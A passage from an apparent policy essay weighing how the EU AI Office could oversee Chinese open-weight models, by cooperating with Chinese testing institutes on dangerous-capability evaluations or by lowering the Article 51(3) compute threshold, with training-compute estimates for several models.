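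Cooperation with Chinese testing bodies would deal with the missing evidence more directly. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and Western models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. These risks largely match those in the Code of Practice. China also has a network of such institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The AI Office could agree on test methods with the institutes, let them examine a model in China before its release, and repeat the tests once the weights are public.

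Critics of this idea can object that an institute dependent on the Chinese state may not report that a national champion has failed, and that good tests for weapons risks contain dangerous knowledge, which the EU should not hand to a foreign government. The AI Office can manage the first danger for open-weight models by checking the scores. Because of the second, the two sides should share methods and results but keep the most sensitive questions to themselves. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, support an international body to monitor AI safety. Through such cooperation, countries would find it easier to agree on a shared method than on a shared law.

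The last proposal is to lower the compute threshold, which the Commission can do by a delegated act under Article 51(3), without new legislation. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B. It would narrowly exclude Kimi K2, whose estimated training compute is 2.98 × 10^24 FLOP, although K2 is hardly less capable than V3. It would also exclude a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however strong the teacher model was.

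A lower threshold would give more companies duties without making those duties easier to enforce against any of them. European start-ups would be the most likely to comply, so they would pay for testing while a laboratory in Hangzhou ignored the rule. The lower threshold would also give the AI Office's small evaluation team more work. Designating the few open-weight models that score highest on tests of dangerous capabilities would cover the important cases.
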